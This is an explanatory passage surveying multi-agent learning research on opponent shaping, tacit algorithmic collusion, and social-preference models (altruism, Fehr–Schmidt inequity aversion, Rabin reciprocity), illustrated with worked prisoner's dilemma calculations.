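LOQA, by Aghajohari and colleagues, assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose an action the higher its expected return, or Q-value. An agent's own behaviour can change those returns, and the agent can estimate the effect from games it has already played, without simulating the other agent's learning. It needs the other agent's rewards to do this. The basic version also requires the other agent's Q-values, but the agent can substitute its own estimates of them.

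In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA reached a policy resembling tit-for-tat after about 15 minutes of training. In the Coin Game, two LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step, against 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate, and an agent that always defected could take little from them. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA, a refinement of LOLA. The gap widened on larger grids, where agents exploring at random rarely discover retaliation because they may need several steps to reach a coin. Every LOQA run met the researchers' strictest standard for reciprocity on grids up to six squares wide, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid wider than three.

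Aghajohari and colleagues also noticed that once both agents cooperated all the time, they could become less likely to retaliate against a defection, because they no longer had any to learn from.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce opponent shaping to a single multiplication. An agent's advantage is how much better things turned out for it than it expected on average. Ordinary policy learning makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

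A₁(t) + βγ · P₁(t) · A₂(t)

Here P₁(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, A₂(t) is the other agent's current advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. P₁ is positive if things have gone well for the agent so far, and the extra term then favours actions that help the other agent. When P₁ is negative, the term favours actions that hurt the other agent.

In the running game, this produces tit-for-tat. If both players start by cooperating at random half the time, each averages 2.75 points. A player's advantage in a round is then +1.25 after mutual cooperation, +3.25 if it exploits the other, −1.75 after mutual defection and −2.75 if the other exploits it. It is positive exactly when the other player cooperated. In the next round, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 points on average and raises the other's by 4.5. After a round of mutual cooperation,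 and ignoring discounting, the extra term favours cooperation by 1.25 × 4.5 × β, or about 5.6β. This exceeds the 1.5-point loss once β is above roughly 0.27. After the other player defects, the extra term counts against cooperating. The agent's objective is still its own return, although it behaves as if it were grateful or resentful.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA contain the same kind of product of advantages, so the three methods are more closely related than they look. Their agents learned to play something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and did about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. The method still needs the other agent's rewards during training to estimate A₂. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but it also means the term doesn't help agents leave mutual defection, which is a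 Nash equilibrium too.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed two of the earlier requirements. LOLA differentiates the other agent's learning step, which is itself a derivative, and the resulting second derivatives take a lot of computation and are noisy to estimate. The new method uses only first derivatives and does not need access to the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

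The agent acts on a long record of play that spans many episodes, during which its naive partners are learning. It maximises its total return over the whole record, so an early act of retaliation gets credit if a partner cooperates more in later episodes. The method also accounts for partners learning from batches of parallel games. With a batch of B games, one action shifts a partner's next update by only about 1/B, but that update then affects all B games that follow, so the method adds up these small effects. When the same kind of model was trained with M-FOS, which puts too much weight on the current episode, the whole group defected.

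The new agents extorted naive learners, as M-FOS had. But when two extortionists trained together, each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both became cooperative. In groups that also contained naive agents, which were short-sighted and greedy, the presence of those agents led the learning-aware ones to cooperate, and cooperation lasted. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents could not get out of mutual defection, because no agent visibly learned within an episode record, so none could discover that retaliation changes other agents' behavior.

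This also explains LOLA's success. When two LOLA agents play each other, each models the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current policy. If the agents look only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles an extortionist, and the pair ends up cooperating. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents look many steps ahead, the modeled learner came to differ from the real opponent, and both agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

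The researchers also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods, froze each other less often and collected more reward. They still exploited naive partners by getting them to do most of the cleaning, though these partners earned more than when they played with agents trained by the other methods.

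Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, did without separate naive learners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents that remember the whole of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed player with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves and adapt during the game, a process known as in-context learning.

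The agents learned to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning on their own payoffs. Because they adapted within each game, other agents could extort them, and mutual extortion again gave way to cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if the researchers either trained them only with other learning agents or told them who their partner was, which removed the need to infer it.

The random partners matter because some of them reciprocate by chance. In the running game, if a partner's a and b are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against 22.5 percent of partners. A learner that meets such a mixture gains by finding out which kind of partner it has, an incentive that is missing when two identical untrained learners play each other.

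Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to foundation models, which already learn in context from varied data. Their evidence comes from small networks playing one two-player game, and the results were mixed. When they trained two extortionists against each other with A2C, a standard algorithm, the pair at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into defection. The agents did discover reciprocity from selfish rewards alone, but they did so because the designers had given them a population of partners to learn it from.

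### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Selfish learners sometimes cooperate without any of these mechanisms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the long-run return from each action in each situation. Without communicating, they learned to charge more than the competitive price, at customers' expense. They also learned a form of strategic reciprocity, answering a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to high prices.

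Suppose that in the running game, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Two firms that cooperate earn 8 together instead of 2. The payoff table leaves out the customers who pay the difference, so a researcher who measures only the players' total would record this as a success. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that set prices this way as an example of systems that each meet their own specification but do harm together.

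In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, Q-learners trained by self-play learn a cooperative rule called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round, and defects otherwise. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating in the running game and one defects. The defector gets 6 points instead of 4 in that round. Both players defect in the next round, so it gets 1 instead of 4, and then both return to cooperating. Gaining 2 points now and losing 3 a round later brings no net benefit if γ is at least two thirds.

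The proof limits what we can conclude from the failures of naive learners, because the outcome depends on the learning algorithm and the training arrangement as well as on the selfish reward. Foerster and colleagues trained separate agents that followed gradients, and they nearly always defected. In self-play, one learned policy controls both players, so when it switches to cooperation, both players switch and get 4 each instead of 1. A regulator can't assume that independent pricing programs will compete just because nobody programmed them to collude.

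### Choosing partners

In all these experiments, the agents could not choose their partners. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2020) in which agents could see how others had recently behaved and choose partners accordingly. The agents sought out cooperators, avoided or retaliated against defectors, and in effect learned tit-for-tat. Leung and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where agents rely on their own experience and on limited observations of how others treat third parties.

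Partner choice changes what a selfish learner learns from defecting. Suppose a defector in the running game can afterwards find only other defectors to play with. It gains 2 points once and loses 3 points in every later round, exactly as under permanent retaliation, so cooperation again holds if γ is at least 0.4. If nobody will play with it, it loses 4 points per round and the threshold falls to one third. The cooperators don't need to give up points to punish defectors, since each simply prefers a partner with whom it gets 4 points to one with whom it gets 0. But they do need other available partners and some record of how those partners have behaved. If defectors can change their names, or strangers' histories are invisible, a defector can move on to a new cooperator each round and collect 6 points every time.

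## What changes when an agent cares about other agents' payoffs?

In the experiments described so far, each agent counted only its own payoff, and whether it cooperated depended on its partners and on how it learned. A designer can instead include other agents' payoffs in the agent's objective. Economists and machine-learning researchers have mostly done this with formulas that depend only on what everyone receives, not on how the others behaved.

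### A fixed altruism weight

Suppose a player's utility is its own payoff plus λ times the other player's, where λ is the altruism weight. In the running game, the row player then has these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 + 4λ | 6λ |
| **Defect** | 6 | 1 + λ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 4 + 4λ ≥ 6, so λ must be at least 1/2. Against a defector, the condition is 6λ ≥ 1 + λ, so a λ of 1/5 is enough. An agent therefore needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 5, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 points and raises the other player's by only 4.

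A player with a weight of 1/3 does the opposite of reciprocating, cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. If it is unsure what the other player will do, it cooperates only when the other's chance of cooperating is one half or less. When two such players meet, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibria, one player defects and gets 6 while the other cooperates and gets 0. Edgeworth's "impure egoist", whose weight lies between 0 and 1, could easily be in this position.

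When two altruists each weight the other's payoff at 1/2 or more, they always cooperate and the dilemma disappears. A weight of 1 has the same effect as giving each player the sum of both payoffs.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. Both thresholds are 1/2 with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA, but in some other prisoner's dilemmas the threshold is higher against a defector than against a cooperator. In every version, an altruist that puts enough weight on the other player's payoff cooperates whatever the other player does.

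### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a different formula. For two players, it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other's. The second term is the loss of utility from being behind, and the third is the loss from being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At a β of 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which they thought implausible. In larger groups, each player compares itself with every other member and averages the losses.

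In the running game, the formula gives these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | −6α |
| **Defect** | 6 − 6β | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if β is 1/3 or more. Defecting is always better against a defector, because a player who cooperated would get nothing and also fall 6 points behind. If both players have a β above 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The dilemma has then become a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does and both prefer mutual cooperation.

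The players may still fail to reach mutual cooperation. A player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 81 percent likely to cooperate. Mutual defection also gives both players equal payoffs, just as mutual cooperation does, so a dislike of inequality gives neither player a reason to leave it. Fehr and Schmidt point out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if just one player has a high enough β.

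### Why people turn down money

Inequity aversion was meant to explain puzzling behavior in the ultimatum game that altruism cannot explain. The game is the full version of Weibull's bargaining example. A proposer can offer a responder any share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If both are selfish, the proposer will offer almost nothing and the responder will accept.

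Fehr and Schmidt collected results from several countries, covering 875 offers. Proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent of the sum in 71 percent of cases, and less than 20 percent in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Responders often rejected low offers. High stakes changed little. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months of the subjects' income, 57 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent.

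An altruist would never reject a positive offer, because rejection leaves both players with less, but an inequity-averse responder might. Suppose the proposer offers 3 of 10 dollars. A responder with an α of 1 who accepts gets 3 dollars but falls 4 behind, for a utility of −1, so refusing is better because it gives 0. In general, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third for an α of 1 and four ninths for an α of 4.

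The model also has to explain why the same kinds of people accept very unequal results in markets. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a version with nine proposers and one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries they studied, the responder was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this however much the proposers dislike inequality, because no single participant in a competitive market can make the result fairer.

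### The dispute over parameters

To check their model against other games, Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of people that fitted the ultimatum results:

| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt described the exercise as a crude first test, but the economist Avner Shaked thought they later described it as something much stronger. In a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005), he argued that the ultimatum game results do not determine the model's parameter values. If a proposer offers half, for example, the model implies only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt picked 0.6.

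Shaked showed that setting β at 0.6 affected how well the model fitted another experiment, in which one proposer faced five competing responders. About 80 percent of these responders ended up willing to accept almost nothing. The model predicts this if at least one of the five doesn't mind being behind and the proposer's β is below 5/6. The first condition has a probability of 83 percent under the chosen mix, and a β of 0.6 meets the second. A β of 0.84 would have fitted the ultimatum results equally well, but 40 percent of proposers would then have failed the second condition, and the prediction would have dropped to 50 percent. Shaked concluded that the second experiment's results had in effect been used to help set β, so they could not also test the model.

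Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the field should tighten its standards, using research on inequity aversion as a case study. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters when new data required it. Three later papers by Fehr, Schmidt and co-authors had used a simpler mix, in which 60 percent of people are selfish and 40 percent have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

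Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed that only their mix fitted. They had reduced the number of types because the later games were hard to solve. Even with two types, the solutions took 10 to 20 pages of appendix. They had also used the same simplified mix for all three games. They argued that a simple, incomplete theory can still be useful. In one later experiment, for example, their model predicted an average effort of 5.4 from workers, close to the actual 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 when employers paid 10.4. They also objected that their critics' preferred explanation, social norms that people bring into the laboratory, could fit almost any result.

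Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called Binmore and Shaked's critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked responded that neither reply had challenged their facts, though they accepted that social preferences are real.

Suppose strangers from the original mix play the running game once, choosing at the same time. Only 40 percent of them have a β above 1/3, so nobody can expect a partner to cooperate with a probability above 40 percent. Even the less envious players in that group need a probability of at least 81 percent to cooperate, so everyone defects. Replacing their β of 0.6 with any other value the model allows would not change this, because the required probability never falls below 63 percent. The simplified mix gives the same result.

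If the players move in turn, the predictions differ. A second player with a β above 1/3 matches whatever the first player did. A selfish first player therefore averages 1.6 points by cooperating (a 40 percent chance of 4 points) and 1 point by defecting, so it cooperates. First players who mind being behind do not risk cooperating. The original mix predicts that 30 percent of first players will cooperate, and the simplified mix predicts 60 percent. So Fehr and Schmidt's qualitative results still hold despite the criticism, but predictions of how many people will cooperate deserve much less confidence.

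The qualitative evidence is mixed. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first players cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously, as the model predicts. According to Binmore and Shaked, about 90 percent of people defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after around ten trials, which also fits the model. But they add that fewer than half of inexperienced players defect, and neither mix can explain that.

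### Prosocial learners

Researchers who wanted learning agents to cooperate built these formulas into the agents' rewards. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which gave fixed, equal weights to their own and their partner's rewards.

In their basic stag hunt, two agents get 2 points each if both hunt a stag. An agent can also forage, which earns 1 point whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets hurt, and the researchers varied how badly. Selfish learners often end up foraging because hunting is risky. Inequity aversion turns the running game into a similar coordination game.

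Suppose a lone hunter loses 2 points. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 3/4 likely to hunt. A prosocial agent also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, so a probability of 3/8 is enough. Once the prosocial agent starts hunting, its partner has more reason to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more altruistic widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. They also proved that if one agent is altruistic enough, both learn to hunt whatever their starting beliefs.

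In their simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also earned more points, so even a designer who cared only about that agent's payoff could have reason to make it prosocial.

This didn't always carry over to larger groups. When five agents each played with all the others, one prosocial agent had little influence. It had much more influence at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the others played only with it. In a third game, five agents each chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest contribution. The group coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

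The researchers also trained pairs of agents on small grids. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game where plants were worth more if both agents waited for them to ripen, because agents moving at random sometimes picked a ripe plant and learned that waiting earned more reward. It helped little in a game with a moving stag, because the stag chased the nearest agent, which usually ran into it alone and learned to stay away.

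Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner could exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. In the running game, a selfish partner defects against the prosocial agent because that earns it 6 points instead of 4. In a stag hunt, when the prosocial agent hunts, the same partner hunts too, because hunting then earns it 2 points instead of 1.

### Guilt and envy in a grid world

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They trained groups of five on two games that later researchers have used many times. In both, an apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste fills the water supply, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean gets no points for cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but an area that agents strip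 bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own score by 1 point and another agent's by 50.

Because agents eat apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

new total = k × old total + latest reward

where k is a number below 1. The best results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This β looks tiny next to the 1/3 that the running game requires, but the formula subtracts it at every step for as long as the lead lasts. If k were 0.95, for example, one apple would count about 20 times over, and the total penalty for eating it while ahead of everyone would be about 1 point, the value of the apple.

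The researchers tested the two halves of the formula separately: the penalty for being ahead, which they compared to guilt, and the penalty for being behind, which they compared to envy. The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly did a lot of cleaning and the group collected many more apples than selfish agents did. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that makes apples grow for the others. But the guilt penalty worked only if most of the group had it.

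Envy had no such effect in Cleanup, but it worked in Harvest even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer, though the group wasted a great deal on fines.

In both games, the formula gave agents early feedback about later harm. Selfish learners have trouble connecting an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later, whereas an inequity-averse agent is penalized almost immediately. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, so part of the apparent effect of fairness comes from making a long-term consequence easier to learn.

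### Groups with mixed preferences

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes that some people care only about their own result, while others want to maximise everyone's combined result, other people's results or their own lead over others.

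In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) represented the split of reward between an agent and the others as an angle. The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a preferred angle and loses utility in proportion to how far the actual angle is from it.

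A target is different from an altruism weight. In the running game, suppose an agent loses d points for each 45° between the result and its target. With a target of 45°, it cooperates with a cooperator if d is at least 2 and never cooperates with a defector, like an inequity-averse player. With a target of 90°, it cooperates with a defector if d is at least 1 but with a cooperator only if d is at least 2, so, like a fixed altruist, it cooperates more readily with a defector than with a cooperator.

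McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward and a measure of equality, which is 1 if all agents get the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
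|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The all-altruist populations earned high total rewards but shared them very unequally. Every agent preferred that others have the apples, but someone had to eat them, so most agents worked for the group while a few specialised in taking the proceeds. Two altruists with a weight of 1/3 face a similar problem in the running game, where one has to defect and the other has to let it.

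McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity helped agents learn more general policies. The median agent did earn more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with a reward of 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But the best mixed result came at an average target of 75°, and they never trained a population in which every agent had that target, so the result might be due as much to the average as to the variety. They trained both kinds of population only at an average of 45°. The mixed populations then collected 764 in Harvest against 666 for the uniform ones, and both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup.

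### Altruism and fairness together

Altruistic agents can get a lot of work done but divide it unequally, while inequity-averse agents can all end up with equally low payoffs. Wei and colleagues used the combined formula described earlier to try to get the benefits of both in pairs of agents.

In a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned in nine of ten training runs with the combined formula, but in only two of ten with Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion. When agents were selfish or received the pair's average reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The combined formula also yielded about 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfishness. Inequity-averse agents evened out their rewards mainly by leaving apples for each other, which does not make more apples grow.

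These agents were very unselfish. After trying a range of settings, the researchers chose one that gave an agent's own reward a weight of 0.3 and its partner's a weight of 0.7. With the running game's payoffs and the Cleanup settings, the formula gives a utility of 4 for cooperating with a cooperator and about 0.01 for exploiting one. This removes the fixed altruist's odd preference for helping defectors. But against a defector, cooperating gives 1.008 and defecting gives 1, so the agent would still slightly prefer to let itself be exploited. With the weaker concern for equality used in Harvest, cooperating with a defector gives 3.3, so the agent would clearly prefer to cooperate.

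### Caring without seeing the rewards

All of these agents need to know what rewards the others receive. A simulation can provide this information, but cars from different manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their rewards to each other. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what reward it would have received in that agent's place. This estimate is used in an ordinary formula for altruism or inequity aversion.

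The researchers tested this in three games, with eight training runs for each method. In Escape Room, a door opens if at least three of five agents pull a lever at once. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door gets 10, so the group can earn at most 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. Altruistic agents reached 17 without seeing anyone else's reward. They had learned from their own exits that an open door was worth 10 points, so they could recognise the benefit to another agent.

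In Cleanup, the most productive group consisted of altruists that could see everyone's true rewards. They collected 1,530 apples, but two of the five did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates of those rewards collected about 12 percent less and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

This does not show that estimated rewards work better than true ones, because the fairer agents also had a "look-ahead", which added the future reward they would expect in each other agent's position. Without it, agents judge each other only by past rewards, so a cleaner looks much worse off than an agent in the orchard, even though cleaning will soon bring the cleaner apples. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a window around itself, the look-ahead misled the inequity-averse agents and their cooperation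 collapsed. Adding the look-ahead to agents that could see true rewards also ruined their cooperation. Altruistic agents kept cooperating if they used the estimates to adjust how strongly they learned from each action, instead of adding them to the reward.

In the third game, a seven-agent version of Harvest, altruists using estimated rewards produced twice as much in total as selfish learners. Altruists using true rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

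The method works best when all agents get rewards for the same things. In one test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The group still cooperated, but those two did not get a larger share of the apples. Agents with access to the true rewards did no better at dividing them. The method also requires each agent to receive everything the others observe and do during training.

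### What happens when someone takes advantage

Almost all of these successes come from groups in which every or nearly every agent cares about the others. Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and Wei and colleagues reported that theirs tended not to punish free-riders.

The fixed altruist fares worst. With a weight of 1/2 or more, it always cooperates in the running game, so a selfish partner that learns will learn to defect and will have no reason to stop. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested strategies that cooperate conditionally in such games.

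Inequity-averse players protect themselves better, because they stop cooperating with someone who defects. In a group, however, this also hurts the members who were cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt analysed a game in which four people can put money into a common fund, and each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every member. People contribute only if they mind being ahead of the others enough, and if even one member doesn't, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. With Fehr and Schmidt's original mix of people, all four members would mind enough in just 2.6 percent of groups. In the experiments they reviewed, 73 percent of people contributed nothing in the last round.

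Cooperation is much more likely if players can punish each other, because envy gives them a reason to punish defectors. Suppose that after a round of the running game, a player can spend a quarter of a point to take one point from the other. A cooperator whose partner defected is 6 points behind. It can spend 2 points to take 8 from the defector, which leaves both with −2. A player with an α of 1 prefers this to staying behind, because its utility is −2 instead of −6. A selfish partner who knows this will cooperate and get 4. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let people punish each other in a common-fund game, about 80 percent contributed everything in the last round.

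A strong dislike of being behind therefore makes cooperation harder when agents can't punish each other and easier when they can. The envious agent in Harvest used punishment to enforce restraint. But punishment meant to close a payoff gap can escalate when several agents use it. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that could see everyone's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and their average total reward was −1,935.

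An envious agent also cannot tell an exploiter from one that was merely lucky. It would fine an agent that happened to start next to a full tree as readily as one that stripped the orchard, since both have more than it does. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter to people but left them out to keep their model simple. Rabin's earlier model included them.

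## How does reciprocity differ from altruism and fairness?

Unlike an altruist or an inequity-averse person, a reciprocal person cares about what the other party meant to do as well as what everyone receives. To include intentions in a utility function, a modeller needs a measure of kindness. Rabin devised one for any two-player game with a finite number of actions.

### Putting a number on kindness

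Call the players Ann and Bob. Rabin compares what Ann gives Bob with what she could have given him. Suppose she expects Bob to take a particular action. Each of her own actions would then give him a certain material payoff. Rabin takes the highest of these payoffs and the lowest that Ann could give Bob without waste. (A choice is wasteful if another choice would make one of them better off and neither worse off.) Halfway between the two is Bob's *equitable payoff*. Ann's kindness is

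(what Bob gets − his equitable payoff) / (the most she could give him − the least she could give him)

Kindness is positive if Ann gives Bob more than his equitable payoff and negative if she gives him less. It is zero if nothing she does can affect his payoff.

We can vary the stakes in the running game by multiplying every payoff by a number X. If Ann expects Bob to cooperate, she can give him 4X by cooperating or 0 by defecting. His equitable payoff is 2X, so cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting −1/2. If she expects him to defect, she can give him 6X or X. His equitable payoff is 3.5X, and the kindness values are again 1/2 and −1/2.

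Ann also judges how kind Bob is to her. She can't see his intentions, so she relies on two beliefs: what she thinks he is doing, and what she thinks he expects her to do. She needs the second belief because it tells her what Bob thought his action would bring her. Her utility is

U = her material payoff + Bob's perceived kindness × (1 + her own kindness)

Being kind to Bob raises her utility if she thinks he is kind, and being unkind to him raises it if she thinks he is unkind. The "1 +" does not affect her choice, because it adds the same amount to the utility of each option. Rabin included it so that being treated badly leaves a person worse off than their material payoff suggests, even after they take revenge. He concedes that it also unrealistically makes someone who exploits a kind person enjoy the kindness, when they would more likely feel guilty.

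A *fairness equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each player maximises its utility given its beliefs, and all of those beliefs are correct. Ann's utilities in the running game are as follows.

| | Both expect mutual cooperation | Both expect mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4X + 0.75 | −0.75 |
| **Ann defects** | 6X + 0.25 | X − 0.25 |

When both expect cooperation, defecting gains Ann 2X in material payoff and loses her 0.5 in the kindness term. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if X is below 1/4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every X, because when both expect defection, defecting gives Ann a higher material payoff and satisfies her wish to hurt someone unkind. *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness* (Baumann and Baumann, 2025) checks the calculation on a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs and finds the same threshold. It also finds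 that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at exactly 1/4, and that there is no equilibrium in which one player cooperates for certain and the other defects for certain.

At the game's original stakes, where X is 1, Rabin's players defect. The threshold of 1/4 doesn't correspond to a specific amount of money, because Rabin never fixed the units of X and regarded his results as qualitative. Kindness is bounded in his model but material payoffs are not, so large enough stakes always outweigh kindness. Rabin thought this was realistic, writing that most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar but accept $1 million out of $10 million.

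Ann may also be unsure what Bob will do. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability p, his perceived kindness is p − 1/2, and she gives up X(1 + p) in material payoff by cooperating. She cooperates if p − 1/2 is at least X(1 + p). When X is 0.1, she must think Bob is at least two thirds likely to cooperate. An inequity-averse player also cooperates only when it is confident enough in the other player, so reciprocity and inequity aversion are hard to tell apart in the ordinary running game.

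### When the other player has no choice

Rabin's next example distinguishes reciprocity from altruism. Suppose Bob is forced to cooperate, perhaps by a law that makes him contribute. Ann can cooperate, which gives them 4X each, or defect, which gives her 6X and Bob nothing. These payoffs are the same as when Bob chooses to cooperate.

Bob can only cooperate, so his kindness is zero. The kindness term drops out of Ann's utility, and she defects because that maximizes her material payoff. As Rabin puts it, "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must." An inequity-averse Ann dislikes being 6X ahead of Bob whether or not he had a choice, so she cooperates if her dislike of being ahead, β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, is above 1/3.

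| Ann's motive | Bob chooses to cooperate | Bob is forced to cooperate | Bob chooses to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Altruism weight above 1/2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequity aversion, β above 1/3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Rabin's reciprocity, X below 1/4 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

(For the two motives that respond to Bob's choice, the table assumes that Ann correctly expects it.)

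Rabin's Ann shows Bob no consideration in the forced case because Rabin left ordinary altruism out of his model. A real person could have both motives and cooperate in each of the first two columns. An experimenter who wants to measure reciprocity should therefore look at how much less people cooperate when the other side had no choice.

### Why new payoffs cannot do the same job

Rabin uses a game about an evening out to show that a modeller cannot always reproduce reciprocal behaviour by changing the numbers in the payoff table. Ann and Bob would each rather go out together than apart, but Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers boxing. If both go to the opera, Ann gets 2X and Bob gets X. If both go to boxing, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different events, both get nothing.

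Suppose Ann expects Bob to go to boxing and thinks he expects her there too. He is doing her no harm, so she goes to boxing and gets X.

Now suppose she expects him to go to boxing but thinks he expects her at the opera. She then sees Bob as giving up a payoff of X to deprive her of 2X, which makes his kindness −1. Joining him at boxing would give her a utility of X − 1, and going to the opera alone would give her 0. If X is below 1, she goes to the opera out of spite. Bob can reason the same way about her, so going to separate events is an equilibrium.

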